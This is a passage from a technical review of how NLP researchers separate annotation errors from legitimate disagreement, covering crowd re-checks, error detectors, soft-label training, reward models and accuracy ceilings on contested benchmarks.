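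Five crowd workers checked each label that Northcutt and colleagues submitted for review. On average across the ten benchmarks, the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the flagged labels as errors. But a label counted as an error whenever fewer than three of the five workers supported it, even if they could not agree on a replacement. Among 1,310 flagged film reviews from IMDB, this rule produced 725 errors, including 552 where no answer had a majority.

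### Checking the same reviews again

Chong and colleagues suspected that many of these workers had been careless, because they spent about five seconds on each review. They repeated the check on the same IMDB reviews and on 1,000 flagged Amazon product reviews. Workers now had to pass a four-question test, and their later work included hidden questions with known answers. The team also recruited only experienced workers from six English-speaking countries and aimed to pay them $10 an hour.

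| | IMDB, first check | IMDB, repeat | Amazon, first check | Amazon, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.131 | 0.464 | 0.014 | 0.556 |
| Majority for the stored label | 585 | 769 | 268 | 490 |
| Majority for another label | 173 | 183 | 302 | 357 |
| No majority | 552 | 358 | 430 | 153 |

Much of the apparent disagreement in the first check came from careless work. Of the 552 IMDB reviews without a majority in that check, 300 had one in the second, and it supported the stored label for 225 of them. Of the 430 such Amazon reviews, 351 gained a majority, which supported the stored label for 211. Deleting the supposed errors after the first check would have discarded hundreds of labels that more careful readers accepted.

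These figures cover only reviews that a detector had already flagged, so they do not show how much disagreement in general comes from carelessness. The remaining disagreement may not all be ambiguity either, because the new workers spent an average of about 12 seconds on each review, roughly half the time Chong and colleagues estimate a person needs to read it.

Experts also labelled 100 of the reviews, which put each review in one of three categories: the stored label was right, another label was right, or there was no agreement. The first check matched the experts' category on 52 reviews, and the second on 72. The experts disagreed with one another on 21 reviews, but the figures imply that the new workers produced a majority on 19 of those. A majority among five people can be as narrow as three to two, so the majority labels hid some of the ambiguity.

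Even when a clear majority of workers choose another label, the stored label is not always wrong. One Amazon reviewer complains that a sponge product is already wearing out and does not match its picture. The stored label is neutral, which in this dataset means the reviewer gave three stars, but the workers judged the review negative. Negative may be the better reading of the text, but the reviewer may have meant to give three stars.

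### Better detectors find more of both

Using the more reliable check, Chong and colleagues compared confident learning with their three-model loss ranking. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every error ranks above every correct label.

| Dataset | Confident learning | Loss, three models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Amazon | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Legal documents | 0.25 | 0.38 |
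| TweetNLP, 5% noise | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| TweetNLP, crowd majority tags | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| SNLI, 5% noise | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Most of the loss's advantage over confident learning comes from the underlying model. Chong and colleagues ran confident learning on simple word-based classifiers but calculated the loss with DeBERTa, a much stronger language model. When they ran confident learning on the same language models, it flagged almost exactly the same IMDB reviews as the loss did, although the overlap on Amazon was smaller.

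The SNLI result is also weaker than it looks, because most of the "errors" in that test are minority labels from three-to-two splits. A detector scores well partly by flagging labels that two of five people chose. On the TweetNLP version with the crowd's majority tags, only 48 per cent of the tags flagged by the loss ranking were wrong when it flagged as many tags as there were errors. The model had learned many of the crowd's mistakes, so it no longer gave them a low probability.

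The IMDB results show most clearly that finding more errors does not mean separating them better from ambiguous cases. Confident learning and the loss ranking each flagged 1,310 reviews. Of those flagged by confident learning, 183 had an agreed replacement label and 358 had no majority label. Of those flagged by the loss ranking, 328 had an agreed replacement and 581 had no majority. The loss ranking found many more errors, but the share of contested reviews among the labels that failed the check was similar, at 64 per cent compared with 66 per cent for confident learning.

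### The test on VariErr

VariErr allows a more direct test because its annotators reviewed their own labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several detectors to rank all 878 distinct labels from most to least suspicious. Under the study's definition, 129 of these labels were errors.

Datamaps, one of the older methods tested, trains a model on the labels and records the probability of each label after every pass through the data. The model should learn a wrong label slowly because similar items contradict it, so a low mean probability suggests an error. A label with probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 per cent after three passes has a mean of 20 per cent, which makes it more suspicious than one that rises from 60 to 90. Metadata Archaeology compares each label's whole sequence of losses during training with those of labels already known to be right or wrong.

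GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead received a prompt containing the premise, the hypothesis and all the annotators' labels and reasons, and estimated the probability that each reason made sense for its label. A label's score was the average probability across its reasons.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 |
| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7 | 18 |
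| Datamaps | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

GPT-4 did much better than the older detectors, but unlike them, it saw the annotators' reasons. A reason such as "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" reveals a misreading that the label alone does not.

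Simple vote counting works well partly because a label counts as an error only if everyone who gave it withdraws it. If each annotator independently withdrew 11 per cent of their answers, a label with one supporter would become an error 11 per cent of the time, and a label with two supporters only about 1 per cent of the time. Using Datamaps to break ties between labels with equally few votes gave the best average precision, 50.4, but this combination still treats a label as suspect when only one annotator chose it.

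Most of GPT-4's false alarms were legitimate readings. Of the 100 labels it ranked most likely to be errors, 46 were errors and at least 43 were legitimate readings of items with several valid labels, since Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that at most 11 fell into neither group. Deleting all 100 would have removed about one legitimate reading for every error removed, and left 83 errors in place.

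Training dynamics do not measure ambiguity well either. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared 29 models with the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI. The rank correlation between the measure behind Datamaps and the entropy of the votes was as high as 0.44 on SNLI items, but only 0.11 to 0.18 on MNLI items. ChaosNLI contains mostly contested items, which probably lowers the correlations, but a detector most needs to recognise ambiguity on those items.

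### Models that write and judge their own reasons

GPT-4 relied on reasons that took the annotators many hours to write. In *EVADE*, Zuo and colleagues had four open models from the Llama and Qwen families write reasons for every possible label on the VariErr items, then judge which reasons held up. They presented the reasons to each model in three ways. The best of the 12 combinations, which used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had an average precision of 26.8 and found 31 errors in its top 100. None of the other 11 beat Datamaps. Llama and GPT-4 are different models, and only GPT-4 had human reasons, so the gap between their scores does not show how much those reasons helped. Both models are far behind the best of late 2026, so their scores are not an upper limit for current models.

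Three of the four models generated reasons for all three labels on every item, whereas the annotators had used an average of 1.76 labels per item. A fluent argument for a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is legitimate. The models also gave lower scores when the input included competing reasons. Llama's average score for its own reasons fell from 0.85 when it scored them one at a time to 0.64 when it was given the reasons from all four models.

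Zuo and colleagues then removed from VariErr the labels that the models had rejected, and trained BERT and RoBERTa on the rest. F1 against the crowd's labels improved in all 24 combinations, but in 23 the predicted label distributions moved further from those of the 100 crowd workers. We would expect this if the filtering had removed minority readings along with errors.

The second measure, however, favours spread-out predictions. Zuo and colleagues trained BERT on a target of one third for each label on every item, which contains no information about the sentences. Its divergence from the crowd was 0.118, lower than the 0.170 it reached when trained on the annotators' actual labels. So a lower divergence does not necessarily mean that a method has identified the ambiguous items.

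### Can a language model replace a hundred annotators?

If a model could predict how 100 people would label an item, researchers could identify contested items without paying for the votes. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, tested this on 341 items found in both VariErr and ChaosNLI. They presented each item as a multiple-choice question and used the probabilities a model gave the three answers as its estimate. Some prompts also included reasons for the labels. The table gives the share of votes that would have to move for the estimate to match the crowd.

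| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The two sentences only | 28.9% | 28.4% |
| One model-written reason for each label | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Model-written reasons, matched to the annotators' labels | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| The annotators' own labels and reasons | 22.3% | 26.9% |

The labels from VariErr's four annotators, taken directly as a distribution, are off by 29.6 per cent. GPT-4o alone was therefore about as accurate as the four annotators, and combining the two worked better than either. GPT-4o's four results rank in the same order by KL divergence, another measure of distance, from 0.265 with only the sentences to 0.187 with the annotators' reasons.

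Model-written reasons for labels worked about as well as human-written ones, as long as the number of reasons for each label reflected the annotators' choices. Without the annotators' choices as a guide, model-written reasons helped GPT-4o slightly and made Llama 3 worse. A model can therefore explain labels so that people don't have to, but it is still valuable to have a few people choose the labels.

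A 2025 competition supports the same conclusion. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports how well the entrants predicted the first-round label distributions in VariErr. The best system, which was based on BERT and learned each annotator's habits, achieved a distance of 0.233. A system that used a language model to generate 128 explanations per item scored 0.308, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always predicting the most common distribution scored 0.595.

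In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model ten examples of each of four annotators' past labels, used it to predict each annotator's answer, and pooled the predictions. This method scored 0.382. All the annotators in the test also appeared in the training data, so the success of these systems does not show that they could predict the labels of annotators absent from it.

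Models trained to reason may be worse at estimating annotator disagreement when people are sharply divided. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned from problems with checkable answers, with chat models built on the same base. The tasks were hate speech, emotion and preferences between chatbot answers, so the results may not carry over to NLI. On items where a large minority disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models made better estimates than the chat models in only 18 per cent of 50 comparisons. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their estimates in 70 per cent. In a sample of 40 items on which the two kinds of model gave different answers, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

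Ni and colleagues chose the divided items so that the minority's share was between a third and a half, which means that answering "50 per cent" every time would miss by at most 17 percentage points. Every prompting method they tested missed by more than that on every dataset, with errors of 19 to 29 points when averaged over model sizes. The best small model trained on thousands of human labels did better than any of the prompted models on four of the five datasets, the exception being hate speech.

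Asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label nearly always gave better estimates than asking it repeatedly for the most likely label and counting the answers, which tend to be too uniform. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) likewise found that different models' labels varied less than people's, even for mathematical texts, where experts can also disagree.

### When a model cleans the test it will take

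Chong and colleagues warn against using their detector to clean a benchmark used to compare different kinds of model, because the cleaning may favour models that resemble the detector. This bias can arise even if people make every correction.

Suppose that 50 labels in a test of 1,000 items are wrong, and that two equally accurate models, A and B, each repeat 20 of these errors, with no overlap. Each model answers the other 30 items correctly. Before any cleaning, each gets credit for the 20 errors it repeats. Researchers then use model A to flag the 30 wrong labels it disagrees with, and people correct them all. Model A now gets credit on all 50 items, including the 20 it answers incorrectly. Model B gets credit on only 10, because the labels on the 20 items it answers incorrectly have been corrected, while the labels on another 20 that it answers correctly are still wrong. Model A therefore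 leads by four percentage points.

Chong and colleagues' results show a related effect. On the TweetNLP version with 5 per cent noise, correcting the most suspicious test tags raised a model's measured accuracy from 89.3 to 92.9 per cent, almost exactly its accuracy against the experts' tags. On the version with the crowd's majority tags, the model still scored 88.5 per cent on the corrected test but only 82.0 per cent against the experts' tags, because the detector and the model had learned the same tagging habits from the crowd.

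The danger is greater if a model also chooses the new labels. On the parachute item, which split 100 annotators evenly, the model's choice would become the gold label, and every later model that chose the other reading would lose a point. The same problem arises if researchers use a model's estimated label distributions to judge how well other models reflect human disagreement.

Using several unrelated models to flag labels would reduce the bias, and checking a random sample of unflagged labels would show what the detectors had missed. Northcutt and colleagues checked such a sample for ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Experts found a clearly wrong label on 17.7 per cent of the flagged images and 3.2 per cent of the unflagged ones. They found that both the stored label and the model's alternative were correct on 13.1 per cent of the flagged images and 9.1 per cent of the unflagged ones.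 The detector was much better at finding labels that needed replacing than images that needed a second label.

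## Should a model be trained on corrected labels, majority labels or all the labels?

A model should be trained on corrected labels if the dissenting labels are errors, and on all the labels if the dissenting ones are valid readings. Most contested datasets contain both, and researchers have rarely separated the two. In experiments so far, training on all the labels has usually made models much better at predicting how people's labels split, but has often improved their accuracy little or not at all.

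### Why the cause of disagreement changes the target

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. With a single stored label, this is the familiar loss −log q, where q is the probability the model gives to that label. With a label distribution p as the target, it is the average loss over the labels, weighted by their shares:

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + Σ pₖ log (pₖ / qₖ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, which does not depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence of the prediction q from p, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts exactly the shares in the target.

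Suppose seven of ten annotators choose entailment and three choose neutral. The table compares the losses of a cautious model and a confident one. The losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Model's probabilities | Loss if the 30% are errors | Loss if the 30% are valid readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 entailment, 0.30 neutral | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 entailment, 0.01 neutral | 0.01 | 1.39 |
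| Lowest possible loss | 0 | 0.61 |

If the votes for neutral are errors, the target is 1 for entailment and 0 for neutral, and the cautious model's loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If they are valid, the target is 0.7 for entailment and 0.3 for neutral, and the confident model's loss is −0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 = 1.39, more than twice the minimum possible loss. Both models rank entailment first, so they have the same accuracy on this item.

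A researcher who cannot tell which explanation is right can train on the average of the two targets, weighted by how likely each explanation is. The expected loss depends only on this average, so if the explanations are equally likely, the best prediction is halfway between the targets, at 0.85 for entailment and 0.15 for neutral.

A model can also learn the 70/30 split from individual votes. If each vote is a separate training example and q is the probability the model gives the majority label, the total loss is −7 log q − 3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove a similar result for a method that draws one vote per item at random before each pass through the data. The method's expected loss equals the cross-entropy against the full distribution.

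Majority voting moves the minimum of the loss for this item to a probability of 1 for entailment, whatever the reason for the three dissenting votes. If 70 per cent of people prefer entailment on each of many similar items, the majority label will be entailment on 78 per cent of them with three votes per item, 84 per cent with five and practically all of them with 100. A model trained on these labels will therefore overstate how far people agree, and more so with larger panels.

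### What each option assumes

Each way of training on contested labels depends on an assumption about why people disagreed. The table applies the main options to the 70/30 item.

| Option | What the model learns from | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the label | One label, chosen after review | The reviewer can identify the one right label |
| Majority vote | Entailment | Dissenting votes contain no useful information |
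| Remove contested items | Nothing | Such items do more harm than good |
| Noise-robust loss | A stored label that the method only partly trusts | Errors follow a pattern that the method can allow for |
| Soft label | 0.7 entailment, 0.3 neutral | Most votes are valid |
| One example per vote | Seven examples of entailment, three of neutral | Most votes are valid |
| One output per annotator | Ten people's separate labels | Annotators have lasting habits and label enough items to reveal them |

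Correcting labels statistically can overrule a clear majority. *More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) fits a model to the votes on the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. Like the Dawid–Skene model, it assumes that each item has one hidden true label, but it treats all annotators as equally skilled. It estimates that a truly neutral item draws 79 per cent of its votes for neutral, 14 for entailment and 7 for contradiction, while a true contradiction draws 66 per cent for contradiction, 31 for neutral and 3 for entailment.

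Under these estimates, an item with no votes for entailment counts as a contradiction once about 30 of its 100 votes are for contradiction, even though the other 70 are for neutral. Gruber and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a neutral item would normally attract some votes for entailment. Their reasoning holds if each item has one true label that annotators sometimes get wrong. But if the 70 annotators who chose neutral had good reasons, the correction would teach a model the less common reading and hide the more common one. The method overruled 16.7 per cent of the neutral majorities.

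Noise-robust methods are designed to reduce the influence of errors without identifying them one by one. A common version uses an estimated transition matrix to work out what the labels would be without errors. Suppose 8 per cent of annotators' votes are slips, roughly the rate on ChaosNLI's easy check items, and the slips fall equally often on the two other labels. An item with 68, 28 and 4 votes would then have underlying shares of about 73, 27 and 0 per cent. This correction removes the third label but leaves most of the disagreement between the other two.

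The calculation fails if annotators' mistakes are concentrated on particular items. Chew and colleagues point out that noise-robust methods often assume label errors are random or depend on the class, because the mechanisms behind real errors are poorly understood. This is consistent with the failure of such methods on Allegro's misfiled products.

Removing contested items avoids having to choose labels for them, but then the model isn't trained on them. Uma and colleagues describe a related approach by Reidsma and op den Akker, who trained one classifier per annotator and had the system answer only when all the classifiers agreed. Its answers were usually right, but it missed many cases.

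Training a separate output for each annotator preserves individual labeling patterns, which a soft label loses. A 70/30 soft label looks the same whether two groups of annotators consistently disagree or all the annotators are unsure, whereas separate outputs can show that the same three people keep choosing neutral. In a 2022 paper on looking beyond the majority vote, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran used a shared network with a separate output for each annotator. Uma and colleagues describe an earlier medical model that predicted each expert's rating of diabetic eye disease and learned how much weight to give each expert. Training such models requires a record of who gave which label, which ChaosNLI does not include, and the models have no output for a new annotator.

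Chew and colleagues suggest testing the annotations before choosing a method. It makes sense to combine the annotators' votes into one label if they appear to share one truth, and to model the distribution or the individual annotators if each has their own. The VariErr data did not clearly meet either of their criteria, so the test would not have settled the choice there.

### When soft labels help

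Early comparisons gave mixed results. Uma and colleagues report that Jamison and Gurevych (2015) found no advantage in training on soft labels over gold or majority labels, but scored their models only against single labels. Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the gold label and, as a second task, the distribution of annotators' labels. It consistently beat a model trained on the gold label alone in part-of-speech tagging and in finding word stems.

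Uma and colleagues then compared a wider range of methods on tasks that included tagging tweets, recognising medical relations, judging inferences and classifying images. Where a large dataset had many judgements per item from good annotators, training on soft labels gave better results than training on majority or even gold labels, whether they scored the models against single labels or distributions. On the other datasets, combining gold and soft labels generally worked best when the test used single labels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on how they were scored.

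Soft labels can help even when an item has only one correct answer. CIFAR-10H, one of the datasets in the survey, contains votes on tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Uma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to pictures that are hard to make out, rather than to pictures that show two things. But if 70 per cent of the pictures with a certain blur show cats and 30 per cent show dogs, the best prediction for such a picture is still 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog, because the blur is the model's only input. The single-label target in the earlier example is therefore right only for errors that a careful reader of the same text could have avoided.

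Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image classifier on 8,000 of the 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10H and tested it on the rest, repeating the experiment with ten random splits:

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 0.575 | 85.7% |
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 0.356 | 86.9% |
| One random vote per pass | 0.505 | 0.352 | 87.0% |

Cross-entropy exceeds KL divergence by about 0.15 in every row. This difference is the average entropy of the annotators' votes, the part of the loss that no training method can remove. The other two methods matched the votes much better than majority labels did and were about one percentage point more accurate. Their results were nearly equal, as the proof predicts. The most accurate method, at 88.2 per cent, ignores disagreement and blends pairs of photographs and their labels.

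The random votes worked only because the classifier kept receiving new ones. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh held each drawn vote fixed for 50 passes, cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669. The expected loss was the same, but a model trained repeatedly on the same vote can memorise it. When they limited the data to between 5 and 50 votes per photograph, drawing votes one at a time did slightly better than using soft labels in all 12 comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for the number of tests.

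### Soft labels for inference

For NLI, the main benefit is again a better match with the annotators' distribution. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa on 2,179 items from ChaosNLI and tested it on 467 others. He compared soft labels with majority labels and with label smoothing, which moves a fixed part of the target from the majority label to all the labels equally:

target for label k = (1 − α) × (1 if k is the majority label, otherwise 0) + α/K

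With three labels and α = 0.3, label smoothing sets the target to 0.8 for the majority label and 0.1 for each of the others on every item. This is the average target that 20 per cent uniform noise would produce. Label smoothing needs no labels beyond the majority label, so comparing it with soft labels shows how much of their benefit comes merely from making the model less confident.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence from the votes | Correlation with human disagreement |
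|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.45 |
| Soft labels | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.64 |

The last column is the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the annotators' votes. Smoothing brought the predictions closer to the votes on average, but only soft labels helped the model identify which items people disagreed about. The gain in accuracy over majority labels was not statistically significant. When Kohli repeated the comparison on different splits of the data, soft labels beat the best version of smoothing on KL divergence in all nine cases, but on accuracy in only two.

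On the most contested third of the items, smoothing with α = 0.5 matched the votes better than soft labels did, with a divergence of 0.143 against 0.167. On the least contested third it did much worse, at 0.265 against 0.121. Its target suits items on which people are widely divided, but it also lowers the model's confidence on clear items.

These results favour soft labels partly because the measure of success is closeness to the votes, which is what soft-label training optimises. Kohli addressed this by training on 80 of the annotators' votes per item and testing against the other 20. Soft labels still had a lower divergence (0.171) than the best smoothing (0.212). This shows the model learned more than the quirks of one sample of votes, but if both groups of annotators tend to make the same mistakes, a model that learns those mistakes will still score well.

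### Do more complex methods work better?

Simple methods have generally performed well against complicated ones. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Training on soft labels and training on each vote as a separate example worked best, beating more elaborate methods, including ones that trained directly on the evaluation measures. The two methods performed similarly, as expected, because their losses have the same minimum when each item carries equal weight.

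Giving clear items more weight has not reliably helped. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, weighted yes-or-no items by the annotators' margin:

weight = |log ((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

A comment that all ten annotators call toxic gets a training weight of 2.40, while one that splits them six to four gets 0.34, so the unanimous comment counts about seven times as much. The idea is that a model should concentrate on avoiding mistakes on clear cases because those mistakes matter more.

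Kang and Mussmann tried weighting the loss, drawing clear items more often, discarding the most contested items and predicting the margin directly. They tested these methods on votes about toxic comments and injured turkeys, and on datasets in which the margin came from blood pressure readings or a language model's ratings. The improvements were mixed or absent. Kang and Mussmann cite earlier research in which the effect of weighting the loss faded as large neural networks trained for longer. Once a network can fit every training label, penalizing some errors more heavily changes little.

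### More labels per item or more items?

On a fixed budget, collecting more labels per item means labelling fewer items. Gruber and colleagues favour more labels per item. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from ChaosNLI and measured how much their statistical model's boundaries between entailment, neutral and contradiction moved. With 1,000 items and five labels each, the boundaries varied widely. With 25 labels each they were fairly stable, and going beyond 50 made little further difference.

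With 100 labels per item, by contrast, the boundaries from 50 items varied noticeably but were on average close to those from the full dataset. With 500 items there was hardly any difference. Fifty items with 100 labels each cost as much as 1,000 items with five, so for this purpose the smaller, densely labelled set is better value.

However, Gruber and colleagues' model uses only the vote counts, not the sentences. It estimates just eight independent numbers, which describe how common three hidden labels are and how people vote on each. A text classifier has to learn how sentences of all kinds relate to one another, and 50 pairs of sentences are very little to learn from. Gruber and colleagues did not test classifiers, so their advice applies more to measuring disagreement than to training.

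Kohli trained a classifier on a fixed set of items, varying the number of votes behind each soft label. The table shows the improvement over training on majority labels for each smaller number of votes, as a share of the improvement with 100 votes.

| Votes per training item | Matching the distribution | Recognising contested items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
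| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three votes give a very poor estimate of one item's label distribution. If the true share for a label is 70 per cent, the standard error of the estimate is 26 percentage points. Three votes still gave most of the benefit for matching the distribution, probably because the classifier averages over many similar items, so the errors in individual soft labels partly cancel out. Identifying contested items takes more votes, because random variation in a small panel can make a clear item look contested, or the reverse.

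Adding a fraction of a vote to every label can make small panels more useful. When Kohli added a third of a vote to each label before calculating the shares, ten votes gave 99 per cent of the improvement in matching the distribution. An item with seven, three and no votes then has a target of about 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03, so the model is no longer trained to give the third label zero probability. The change did not significantly improve the recognition of contested items.

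The savings are somewhat overstated, because Kohli used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training. The experiment also does not compare extra votes with extra items. Chen, Yu and Bowman made that comparison with a fixed budget and found that labelling new items worked better than adding labels to the same ones. Labelling new items is therefore probably the better use of a budget for a classifier that only has to name the most likely label.

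### Teaching a language model to predict the votes

Recent work applies the same idea to large language models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with seven billion parameters, to write out a probability for each label. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same question and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer's reward was

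reward = normalised entropy of the votes × (1 − distance from the votes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. The entropy term is 0 for unanimous items, 0.56 for a 70/30 split among three possible labels and 1 for an even three-way split. The entropy term is meant to give contested items more influence, the opposite of Kang and Mussmann's weighting. The table gives the results on ChaosNLI.

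| Training | Distance from the votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching the votes | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| The same, with the entropy term | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from people's votes. Rewarding a match with the votes improved both accuracy and closeness to the votes. The gain in accuracy is larger than Kohli's, perhaps because the majority-label version found only 33 per cent of the contradictions, compared with 72 per cent for the full method. Wu and colleagues note that a reward for the majority label gives the model less to learn from, because a partly right answer earns little reward. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a more informative reward rather than from the minority readings.

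The entropy term should have almost no effect under the formulas in the paper. For each item, the training method subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose two answers to the same item have rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 before weighting. Their average is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so their scores are +1 and −1. An entropy term of 0.5 halves the rewards to 0.4 and 0.3. The average is then 0.35 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the scores are still +1 and −1.

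The weighting is the same for every answer to an item, so it cancels out except on unanimous items, from which the model learns nothing, and items whose answers have nearly identical rewards. The further gain of about three points in accuracy may therefore come from variation between training runs, or the program may differ from the published formula.

Results on other data were weaker. On GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled by emotion, replacing the majority-label reward with the full method reduced the distance to the votes from 0.542 to 0.465. But accuracy rose only from 59.5 to 60.0 per cent, and F1 averaged over the emotions fell from 0.591 to 0.589. Removing the entropy term improved the distance to 0.449 and accuracy to 61.1 per cent, but lowered F1 to 0.544.

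An older approach also remained competitive. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the full method had an accuracy of 77.5 per cent and a distance of 0.191, while a 2022 system that Wu and colleagues cite had an accuracy of 79.4 per cent and a distance of 0.181. The experimental set-ups differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the task requires a larger language model or reinforcement learning.

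Training on a single gold label can have odd effects on items that annotators disagree about. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele studied LoRA, which adapts a language model by training a small number of added parameters. In all 25 conditions tested, items with more disagreement in ChaosNLI tended to have higher losses over the course of training, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.43.

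On contested items, the loss on the gold label even rose during training. This hardly happened when Steele trained all the parameters, where a direct comparison was possible. The model may have been moving towards another valid reading or becoming more confident in a wrong one, and we can't tell which from the loss on a single label.

### Disagreement about which answer is better

The same choice arises when people's preferences shape a chatbot's behaviour. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes up human label variation in post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a language model after its initial training on text. (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself.) In a common form of post-training, annotators compare two answers, A and B, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score, r. The scores determine the predicted share of people who prefer A:

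P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Developers usually train the reward model with cross-entropy, so the 70/30 calculation applies here too. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A and every vote counts, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the developers keep only the majority's choice for this pair, the loss keeps falling however large the difference gets. Across many similar pairs with five votes each, majority labels would favour A 84 per cent of the time, and the difference would settle at about 1.6, nearly twice the value from counting every vote.

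The larger difference is an improvement if the 30 per cent misread the question or clicked the wrong button, but it exaggerates how much better A is if they have different but reasonable tastes. Even with the correct difference of 0.85, one score per answer cannot show whether everyone slightly prefers A or two groups have firm and opposite preferences. A reward model with separate outputs for individuals or groups could distinguish these cases, provided the data record who made each choice.

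Counting every vote does not ensure that the chatbot's answers reflect the minority's preference. Developers often train a chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. If it originally gave A and B equally often, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is a ratio of e^(0.85/β) to 1 in favour of A. With β = 1, the chatbot gives A 70 per cent of the time, like the annotators. With β = 0.1, it gives A nearly 5,000 times as often as B, even though the reward model has learned the 70/30 split correctly.

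## What does accuracy measure when the labels are contested?

On contested items, accuracy measures how well a model predicts the vote of one panel of annotators. That vote depends partly on chance, so even a model that understands the text perfectly will lose points.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer entailment on an item, 40 per cent prefer neutral, and the gold label is the majority vote of five people picked at random. Neutral wins if at most two of the five choose entailment, which happens with probability

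0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.317

A model has no way of knowing which five people voted. Its best policy is to answer entailment, which matches the gold label about 68 per cent of the time. If a fifth of a test set consists of such items and everyone agrees on the rest, the highest accuracy any model can expect is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.683 = 0.937

or about 93.7 per cent. This is the accuracy ceiling. For any test set, it is the average, over all the items, of the probability of each item's most likely gold label.

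Whether correcting labels can raise the ceiling depends on why annotators disagree. If entailment is the only correct label and the votes for neutral are mistakes, a careful review will change the wrong gold labels to entailment, and a perfect model can then score 100 per cent. If both labels are defensible, a review has nothing to correct. A larger panel raises the ceiling, to about 99.6 per cent with 100 votes per item, but only because the majority becomes easier to predict. A model then scores well by predicting the more popular reading, and it still loses a point for an answer that 40 per cent of people would give. On an evenly split item, the best model matches the gold label half the time, however many people vote.

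ChaosNLI gives a rough idea of the highest accuracy such a model could reach on real benchmarks. Its larger panel of annotators overturned enough gold labels that a model that always predicted the panel's majority would score at most 96.2 per cent on SNLI's development set and 94.9 per cent on MNLI's.

A model can score above the ceiling, because the ceiling is an expected value. In a test of 1,000 items, 200 of them split 60/40, the best model's score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points because of chance in who voted. A score of 94.5 per cent would not be surprising, but 98 per cent would probably mean that the model had seen the test labels during training or had learned the habits of the particular people who supplied them.

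Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to look for items with wrong labels. A model that answers well should usually disagree with a wrong label, but one reward model agreed with 78 per cent of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with test data leaking into training, or with excessive tuning to the benchmark.

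### Do wrong labels change which model wins?

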